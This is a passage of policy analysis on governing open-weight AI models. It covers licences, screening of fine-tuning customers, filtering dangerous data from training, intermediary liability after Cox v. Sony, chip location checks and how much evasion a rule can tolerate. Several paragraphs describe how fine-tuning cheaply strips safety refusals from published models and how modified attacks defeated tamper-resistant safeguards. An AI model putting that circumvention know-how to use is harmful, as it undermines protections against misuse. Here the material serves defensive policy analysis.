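That is a large number, but it may be a minority of what had been available. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads between them. If the two counts are comparable, people reposted about

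5,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 14%

of the models where 404 Media found them. Others may have moved to places that journalists didn't search, and users would presumably have saved the most popular ones first. Nobody has measured how many people then gave up, as economists did after police closed pirate sites.

Having to search may deter someone who wants a picture of a celebrity, but probably not someone who badly wants a particular model and needs only one surviving copy. Removing a model is therefore most useful in the first hours, before many people have downloaded it. Removal also makes a harmful model harder for newcomers to find by accident.

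Copyright holders may now have their own reason to demand removals in Germany. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes a Munich ruling of July 2026. The court held that a model that has memorised songs is itself an illegal copy of them if it is hosted on German servers. Britain's High Court has taken the opposite view of model weights, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Removals under the Munich approach would depend on the songs in a model's training data, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

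### What a licence can forbid

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and many licences prohibit harmful uses. Developers can use these conditions to try to regulate fine-tuning without a government having to pass a law. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, argues that the conditions may have little force in an American court.

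A film studio can sue a stranger who copies its film because copyright binds everyone. But Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, a program sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes methods and processes, and weights are closer to a procedure than to a piece of writing.

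The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, while nobody wrote the weights. No court had settled the question when they published.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts a licence that forbids disabling a model's safeguards, then gives the file to a friend, as open-weight licences generally allow. The friend hasn't agreed to the licence, so isn't bound by it. With ordinary open-source software, the developer could threaten to withdraw the friend's permission to copy the code, but that threat has no force if copying never needed permission.

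American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks also do little to restrict fine-tuning of downloadable models. The developer has already handed over the whole model, so someone who fine-tunes away its safeguards hasn't broken into anything. The US Copyright Office's position is that fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid its safeguards does not count as breaking a digital lock.

By 2025 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley suggest that the companies fear a win could hurt them. They trained their own models on other people's websites, often against the websites' terms, and a ruling that made terms of use easier to enforce could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators forbid harmful uses directly. A statute would also bind the student's friend, but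 investigators would still have the same difficulty finding him.

Licences probably work better on large businesses than on individuals. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model's licence imposes commercial obligations on companies that sell access to it and earn more than a set amount. Such a company advertises the model it sells and has lawyers who would rather negotiate than test the law. In 2024 a US government agency discussed having officials approve licences before developers release weights. That might improve the conduct of these companies, but a hobbyist could ignore an approved licence as easily as any other.

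### Screening customers who pay for fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can check who the customer is, inspect the data, test the finished model and monitor how people use it, and a regulator could require it to do all four.

Besides inspecting the data, the company has to test the fine-tuned model, even if the job looked harmless. Henderson and Lemley note that safeguards are brittle and that customers can weaken them by accident while using the developer's own tools to adapt a model to an ordinary task. The company can automate the tests and refuse to run any model that fails.

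Customers the company turns away can still fine-tune an open-weight model. Screening therefore denies them only the best closed model's lead over the best open one, which is currently about three months of progress in general and six or seven in hacking. If developers stopped publishing weights, screening would gradually deny them much more.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

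Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests. The model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals by further training. The House committees put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to withstand simulated attacks and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that modest changes to the attack could defeat this method and a similar one. Henderson and Lemley concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet reliably prevent harmful modification of a published model.

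Fine-tuning cannot uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pre-training several models with 6.9 billion weights. To filter the training data, they searched it for terms connected with biological weapons, had a small AI model review the matching documents, and removed those it judged dangerous. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

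The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially, and held out more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. This is the strongest published result of its kind, but the largest attack required only

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about nine hours on one H100. A determined group could afford far more. Its main difficulty would be to collect enough suitable text and to understand it well enough to choose. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that somebody put in front of them, for example through a search tool.

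Other attempts to filter training data have had smaller effects. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from about 34% to 31%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the reported 33% reduction is in the model's margin above guessing, which was small even without filtering.

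Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, it filtered material about cyberattacks out of the later stages of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the model's scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
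| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without filtering, the additional training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Two things probably explain why the reduction wasn't larger. First, the new model started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Second, a model that gets better at writing and repairing software also gets better at finding flaws in it. Developers can't leave out programming the way they can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, which a customer-service model doesn't need.

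These scores describe the model as Moonshot released it, and someone could presumably recover some of the lost ability by fine-tuning it on hacking. An attacker might not bother, since the DeepSeek model scored higher without fine-tuning. Filtering by one developer has a limited effect while others publish unfiltered models of similar ability. A rule would have to apply to all the main suppliers, most of which are currently Chinese companies.

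### How a published model differs from a pirated film

A published model can spread like a pirated film, but before publication a government is in a far better position to prevent copying than a film studio is. A studio has to show a film to people to earn money from it, and any of them may copy it, whereas an AI company can sell a model's answers for years while keeping the weights on its servers.

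A model's answers can help others imitate it. The House committees cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. These developers still had to train their own models with large amounts of hardware, whereas a film pirate only has to copy the film.

Models also become outdated faster than films. People still want to watch films from 2023, but few businesses would choose a language model of that age. If developers stopped releasing new downloadable models, the existing ones would fall behind hosted services. Most ordinary users would gradually switch to those services, and fewer people would have a reason to keep fine-tuning the old models.

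The danger from old models doesn't fade at the same rate. An old model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers if defenders use newer models to repair those flaws. But a model doesn't have to be the best to cause harm. According to public reports cited by the House committees, an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The danger lasts longer in biology, because a pathogen remains a threat until there is a vaccine or treatment, however old the model that explained how to make it.

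Existing weights can also be improved, as those of Kimi K3 were within three months. Improving them that much would take a data centre's worth of chips, so a halt to new releases would restrict hobbyists much more than it would restrict companies or governments.

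## Enforcing through internet providers, cloud companies and chip sellers

File-sharers need an internet connection, and people who train models need a chip or access to someone else's. Enforcers like to act through the companies that supply these things, known as intermediaries, because there are few of them, they are easy to find and they have money to lose. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, has about 6 million subscribers. A copyright holder who wins a case against Cox can change how it treats all of them, whereas suing a single subscriber affects one household.

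In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas gives much the same explanation for the music industry's interest in internet providers. Piracy is so widespread, he writes, that pursuing individuals "does little to stem the tide". The industry still lost the case, and the reasons matter to anyone who hopes to make cloud companies responsible for what their customers train.

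### The case against Cox

Sony and other music companies hired a monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, to log the IP addresses of people sharing songs and notify their internet providers. One provider, Cox, received 163,148 notices in about two years.

By its own account, Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice. If more notices arrived, it cut off the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices it could end the service altogether. It did so to 32 subscribers in those two years, or one for every

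163,148 ÷ 32 ≈ 5,100

notices. Over the same period it disconnected hundreds of thousands of people who hadn't paid their bills. Sony also quoted Cox employees who were unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to keep the subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that copyright holders identified. Like France's figures on repeat offenders, that percentage may include people who merely escaped further detection.

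The music companies sued Cox in 2018 over 10,017 works. The jury decided that Cox had infringed wilfully and awarded them $1 billion, or about $100,000 a work.

Sony relied on two kinds of liability for other people's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. An appeals court rejected this claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Contributory liability applies to a company that helps others infringe. The appeals court upheld the verdict on this claim because Cox kept serving accounts it knew people were using for piracy. It sent the case back for a jury to reconsider the damages.

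On 25 March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the verdict on contributory liability. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and that a copyright holder can prove that intent in only two ways.

The first way to establish liability is to show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled on this basis against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software and marketed it to Napster's users as a tool for getting copyrighted music. The second is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. In 1984 the Court found that the Betamax video recorder did have such a use, because people could record a television programme and watch it later. Internet access also has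 lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy, though weakly, so it was not liable merely for knowing that some customers were pirates.

Law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seems to have discarded a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Under that standard, a company was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the decision is likely to affect a similar suit in which music companies want up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

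### The concurrence and the lost incentive

A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects internet providers from liability if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers and reasonably implement it. Cox couldn't use this protection because a court had found its policy inadequate. Sony argued that Congress would not have protected providers if they couldn't be liable otherwise. Thomas answered that the law only creates a defence and doesn't make anyone liable.

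Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have allowed liability for aiding and abetting. Under that older doctrine, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen. But the knowledge has to be specific. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers, which knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, because Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. Sotomayor concluded that Sony could not prove that Cox intended to help pirates.

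She also warned that providers no longer have a reason to act against piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who tells it that a competitor cut him off after years of piracy.

Suppose that a subscriber pays $70 a month, or $840 a year. When each work could cost Cox $100,000, it made financial sense to disconnect a repeat infringer once the chance of having to pay for even one work exceeded

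840 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.8%.

After the ruling, a provider that only knows about the piracy faces no such cost, but it still loses $840 if it disconnects the subscriber. Providers may keep sending warnings for other reasons, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether they do.

### What the ruling means for cloud companies and model hosts

The decision indicates how an American court might treat a law that forbade people to train certain models but didn't mention the companies they use. A cloud company that knew only that some of its customers broke the law would be in much the same position as Cox. So would a website hosting models that some people download for forbidden fine-tuning. But the decision interprets copyright law, so it doesn't determine what a law on AI training could require.

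A company that advertised its chips as ideal for disabling safeguards would look more like Grokster. Very few services would fail the other test, because the same software can remove a model's safeguards or teach it to answer questions about hotel bookings.

Cloud companies might still be at greater risk than Cox was. They usually charge by the hour, so they earn more when a customer runs an illegal job, and they can stop any job on their machines. Both facts would support a claim of vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not consider. A cloud company that tested a customer's finished model and found it dangerous would also know something much more specific than Cox learned from a list of IP addresses. That would matter under Sotomayor's approach, though probably not under Thomas's.

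A host may also break a rule itself. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* notes that the Cox ruling does not directly affect companies' liability for their own infringement. If a law banned distributing a certain kind of model, a website that offered one for download could not use Cox as a defense.

Legislators can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing an intermediary's duties into the statute. Thomas notes that Congress ordinarily does this when it wants one party to be liable for another's conduct. A training law could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, keep records of large jobs and stop a job when a regulator sends a valid order. The 1998 law shows that offering companies protection from liability gives them little reason to act unless they would be liable without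 it.

The size of the penalty also needs care. The earlier example of automatic monitoring produced 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so a flagged job had about a 0.94% chance of being illegal. If the cloud company earns $10 from a job and must pay $10,000 for each illegal one that it lets through, the expected penalty for running a flagged job is

0.0094 × $10,000 = $94.

The company would refuse all 10,094 flagged jobs, nearly all of them legal. With a penalty of $500, the expected cost falls to $4.70 per job, and the company would run them all. A legislature could reduce the problem by penalising companies for ignoring a specific notice or failing to investigate an alarm, instead of for missing an illegal job.

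### The companies behind a training run

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the AI chip supply chain in an interview about a study of chip tracking (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller may each handle a chip before the final customer gets it, and every sale is an opportunity to divert it. Nvidia is therefore easy to regulate, but it often doesn't know who ends up with its products.

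There are many cloud companies besides the few famous ones. Most members of the i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). A duty that applied only to the largest clouds would leave customers many others to choose from.

Rules are harder to write for platforms that pool other people's machines, because the platform finds the customer but somebody else owns the hardware. The law would have to specify which of them checks the customer's identity. If an organiser decides which machines may join, as Pluralis did, a regulator can require it to keep records.

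### Identity checks for cloud customers

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. The companies would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could help train a large AI model for use in cyberattacks, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Companies that disobeyed could face heavy civil and criminal penalties.

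The rule has stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted. In 2026, VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's blog post, still described it as awaiting a final version, more than two years after the proposal. Cloud companies would have a year to comply once the rule was final. One of the two executive orders behind it, the AI order, ended in January 2025.

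As proposed, the rule would not affect an American who rents a chip from an American company. A wider version would give investigators a verified name for the person who paid $10 for the 3.4-hour job described earlier, but they still wouldn't know that the job was illegal. Identity checks are most useful once investigators have traced a particular account through other evidence, such as a published model or a tip. They would help more with a run split among several clouds, since a regulator could find all the accounts belonging to one organisation.

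### Finding out where chips are

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, relying on sellers to control where the hardware goes. Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner reports. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, that is about 15 times the number needed to reach California's threshold in 100 days. The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows whether those account for half of the trade or a tenth.

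*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some of the likely routes, including purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and one company's imports of $4.6 billion of chips.

Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure, but smuggled chips can't be copied the way a leaked film or model can. A measure that stops most smuggling therefore deprives buyers of most of those chips. A measure that stops most leaks of a film may change almost nothing, because one leak can supply everyone who wants a copy.

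A location check would show whether an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

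½ × 300,000 × 0.01 = 1,500 km.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply this quickly, the chip isn't in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. The check identifies only the chip's region, so it suits export controls better than a search for small sites within one country.

Feldgoise and his colleagues compared timed signals with physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and analysis of the networks a chip connects to. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four requirements. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results. He says it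 is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require something like this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators expected to add it to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November they were still negotiating, and the final text was due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

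The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and inspections. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects to the bill calling the inspections "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can remove the evidence first.

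The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The company already offers customers a tool that could indicate which country their chips are in.

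### Rewards for insiders

People who work for an intermediary, or for its customers, often know about a violation long before the government does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report illegal chip exports and protect them from retaliation. A person whose original information led to a penalty would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

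In its briefing *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, the think tank IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself, since penalties would fund the rewards. Congress would model it on a scheme for reporting securities fraud, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, Senator Mark Warner's office announced on 22 May 2026 in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. A House committee had approved its own version a month earlier (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and in June the bill was awaiting action in the House. The bill covers only exports, so a government would need a similar law to reward people who report illegal training.

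Rewards would matter most for operations of moderate size. In the earlier example, 200 people who each had a 1% chance of reporting a hidden run gave an 87% chance that somebody would report it. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance would rise to 98%. With 20 people, the same change would raise the overall chance from 18% to 33%. A hobbyist's case would attract few informants, because 30% of a small fine is very little money.

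### Rahman's ratings of possible measures

In his May 2026 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman also rated six measures that a government might take against networks like the ones he simulated. Those networks exceeded every threshold with unregistered hardware, at modelled costs from $1.6 million to $3.8 billion. He rated each measure on the assumption that the government had put it into effect.

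| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
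| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry would list each chip's owner and record every transfer until the chip is scrapped. An organisation that trains across many sites needs extra chips, so it would have more purchases to explain. If the chips also report their locations, a sudden loss of reports from many of them would itself be a warning sign.

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware, so they could work immediately. A training run spread over hundreds of sites involves many more people than one in a single building, and any of them could report it. Rahman rates the rewards low against states because such a programme mostly can't reach a foreign government's staff.

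The memory limit would supplement existing ways of measuring hardware. The 2023 US executive order, for example, required a group of chips to be reported only if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s, regardless of its memory. Memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. He estimates this would raise the cost of secretly reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations, with four to eight chips, would fall below the limit.

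For inspections, he cites the 18 a year that the United States and Russia each carried out at the other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Random visits at that rate would find little. If 1% of a country's computing sites belonged to illegal runs, 18 visits would have only a

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

chance of reaching even one of them. Inspectors would need the registry or an informant to tell them where to look. One successful visit could then expose the rest of the network, which is why Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated way.

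Caps on connection speed would hinder private groups only if the government slowed everybody's internet. Monitoring traffic would be easier to introduce but would achieve almost nothing, because most traffic is encrypted and a training run needs less bandwidth than an average American household's connection provides.

Rahman also recommends conventional financial investigation, since authorities already have experience of finding people who split payments to avoid reporting rules.

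The cost estimates come from a simulation, but the ratings are Rahman's own judgements, supported by reasons and precedents rather than measurements. The simulation extrapolates to more sites and larger models. Its main efficiency estimates are based on experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights, which Rahman applied to models 10 to 300 times larger. He considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. Passing a compute threshold also wouldn't guarantee a correspondingly good model. The $3.8 billion network would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but its model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

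### Chips and people these controls would miss

Location checks work only on chips that support them. Rahman says that current hardware lacks the necessary mechanisms and that manufacturers can add them later only if a chip already has suitable firmware (built-in software). Many types of chip already in use would therefore remain untracked until they wore out, and an organisation could combine them with newer ones.

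IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, however, concludes that software-only location verification looks feasible and fairly cheap. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. The gap may therefore be smaller than Rahman suggests for recent Nvidia data-centre chips, and larger for older models and for chips from other companies. As an American export law, the Chip Security Act covers neither chips that Huawei makes in China nor chips that stay in the United States.

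Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether hardware will remain a reliable point of control, an objection that is strongest for small models. Developers are learning to do more with weaker chips, small specialised models are becoming more valuable, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it.

Hardly any of this would affect someone who fine-tunes a model at home. One graphics card is far below a limit of 16 H100s, whether the regulator measures speed or memory. A location check would show that a gaming card is in a home, which is normal, and inspectors would have no reason to visit. To cover such people, a government would have to register consumer hardware and monitor how it is used.

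### Privacy, cost and concentration of power

Critics of chip tracking worry about privacy and security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the new functions could give attackers a way into the systems that the chips run. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that timed signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Their privacy argument is good, because the signal measures only distance and need not reveal the user's data. Identity checks and inspections of training data are much more intrusive than timed signals. But the privacy argument doesn't address the security risk, which depends on how well engineers build the system and who can change its software.

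Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location doesn't show what it is used for. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, but a location check can still provide a lead when a chip turns up in the wrong country. Feldgoise says export enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, not to prevent every diversion. The objection is stronger against using location checks to enforce a training rule, because such a rule depends on how the chip is used.

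Much of the cost of identity checks is the same for companies of any size. Suppose that staff and software for the checks cost $200,000 a year. A cloud company with a million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, and one with 500 customers would pay $400. Small companies might close or sell out to larger ones, leaving a few firms to decide who can rent powerful chips. Cost is a weaker objection to the export bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies sell more chips abroad, since the government could approve exports that it would otherwise have to block.

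Some hardware controls would concentrate power in the government instead. Rahman mentions a proposal for chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licences. An official who can refuse a renewal can halt a rival's research or a newspaper's servers as easily as an illegal training run. Legislators could reject this proposal and still adopt location checks, which report where a chip is but cannot switch it off. They could also require a court order before any company has to cut off a customer.

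Exempting small jobs would ease the burden on small companies. If cloud companies had to check identities only for jobs above 10²² FLOP, the point at which the draft treaty requires approval, the rule would apply to customers who rent about 7,000 H100-hours or more, which would cost about $21,000 at the threshold. Most small customers would be exempt, but so would a person running a $10 fine-tuning job. To reach that person, a government would have to drop the exemption and accept the burden on everyone else.

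## Judging how much evasion a rule can tolerate: three worked cases

Anti-piracy policy can succeed while many people keep pirating, but a rule meant to keep a dangerous AI model out of everyone's hands may fail if one capable person ignores it. How much evasion a government can accept therefore depends on both the number of remaining violators and the harm each could do.

### What the remaining violators can still do

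Suppose that 1,000 people or groups would be willing to train a forbidden kind of model, and that a rule deters 98% of them, leaving 20. If each has an independent chance p of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of n violators does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody knows p for any real model, so the values in the table are invented. The last column gives the number of violators at which the overall chance reaches about 1%.

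| Chance that each causes serious harm | At least one, out of 1,000 | At least one, out of 20 | Violators for a 1% overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 18% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% | 100 |

A government that will accept a 1% chance of serious harm must deter 99.9% of these people if each has a 1% chance of causing it, but only 90% if each has a 0.01% chance.

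The chance of at least one harm is the right measure for a disaster nobody could recover from. For lesser harms, such as a hacked bank, the average number matters more. If each person has a 1% chance of causing such a harm, 1,000 people would cause ten on average and 20 people would cause 0.2, so the rule prevents 98% of them.

These figures depend above all on the assumption that people who obey the rule are as dangerous as those who don't. That is unlikely, because someone planning an attack has more reason to ignore the rule than a hobbyist does. Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 carry a 1% risk each, the other 980 carry only 0.01% each, and the rule deters exactly those 980. The rule still deters 98% of people, but it reduces the chance of at least one serious harm only from 26% to 18%.

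The calculation also leaves out what people can do without breaking the rule. Suppose each person carries a 0.01% risk, four-fifths of which comes from models they can already download. The 980 people who obey still have those models, so the overall chance falls from about 10% to 8%, not to 0.2%.

Finally, the violators may not act separately. If one of the 20 publishes a forbidden model, the 980 can download it without training anything.

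### A licence for all fine-tuning of capable models

Suppose a law requires a licence to fine-tune any model that scores above a set level on certain tests. The law would apply to hobbyists, students, safety researchers and businesses such as Airbnb. Officials would learn of violations mainly when somebody published a model, rented a chip or told someone who then reported it.

If the statute required it, websites that host models could ask for a licence number with each upload, and cloud companies could ask for one before a training job. But no company would be able to check when someone uses their own gaming card to train a model already on their hard drive. The easiest response to enforcement would be to train at home and keep quiet about it, much as French file-sharers moved to streaming sites that the warning system couldn't monitor.

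The burden would fall almost entirely on harmless users, because few people with a dangerous purpose would apply. If 200,000 people a year applied and each spent three hours on the application, they would spend 600,000 hours, or about 330 years of full-time work, not counting the time officials took to read the forms.

If the licence deterred 90% of the 980 low-risk people in the mixed group and 20% of the 20 high-risk people, it would stop 886 of the 1,000. The chance of at least one serious harm would fall from 26% to 16%.

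Scher and colleagues don't attempt anything like this in their draft treaty. Their timetable for registering chips sets a date for each size of cluster, but the entry for a single H100 is "Never".

A general licence would therefore be a poor defence against rare but severe harm. It could improve how businesses and websites handle modified models, but a narrower law could achieve most of that improvement by placing duties on model hosts and companies that sell fine-tuning, while letting everyone else continue without a licence.

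### A ban on volunteer pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP

A ban on large volunteer runs would bind far fewer people, namely the organisers and, if legislators chose, the contributors.

People with gaming cards would take a long time to reach the limit. The Pluralis network performed 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days, so at that pace it would need

10²⁴ ÷ (2.6 × 10²²) × 40 ≈ 1,500 days,

or more than four years. Covenant-72B's contributors had the equivalent of about 300 H100s between them, enough to reach the limit in a little over three months at 40% of top speed. The ban would therefore mostly affect people who own or rent data-centre chips.

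An agency could find such a run easily because the organisers have to recruit in public. It could order them to stop and require cloud companies to cut off contributors who rent chips from them. If the network pays contributors in cryptocurrency, a government could also ban exchanges from trading it, which would make the payments less useful.

Some organisers would move abroad or keep their runs just below the limit. Others might try to build a network that nobody controls. A wealthier group might not need volunteers, as Rahman's simulation showed, so the ban would need a hardware rule to support it.

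The ban would deprive lawful users of some things that large companies may not provide. Kryś and colleagues point out that people could train a shared model on private records, such as conversations or data from cars, without handing the records to a central organisation. They also see collectively owned models as a possible check on the power of a few companies.

In return, the ban would currently prevent very little. Anyone can download a much better model than Covenant-72B, and a law aimed only at volunteers would leave a company free to train and publish the same model. Covenant-72B doesn't yet support Epoch AI's forecast that better chips and methods would keep volunteer-trained models from trailing far behind the leading ones.

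A government could probably enforce this ban against most open projects, but it has little reason to do so unless companies stop publishing stronger models.

### Registration of hardware clusters

Anyone with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty, would have to register. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 1,000 within ten days. They allow 100 days for clusters of more than 100 and two years for the rest.

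Satellites can detect the largest sites and their power lines, but for clusters of 100 chips, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews, inspections, undercover purchases and monitoring of the black market. Chip makers, distributors, server companies, repair shops and the technicians who install cooling equipment could help. Governments could also buy chips from owners or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored building.

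Some owners would split their hardware into smaller sites, use older chips or buy smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s. If a register covered 99% of it, the missing part would equal

15,700,000 × 1% = 157,000 H100s,

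more than five times what an organisation would need to reach California's threshold in 100 days.

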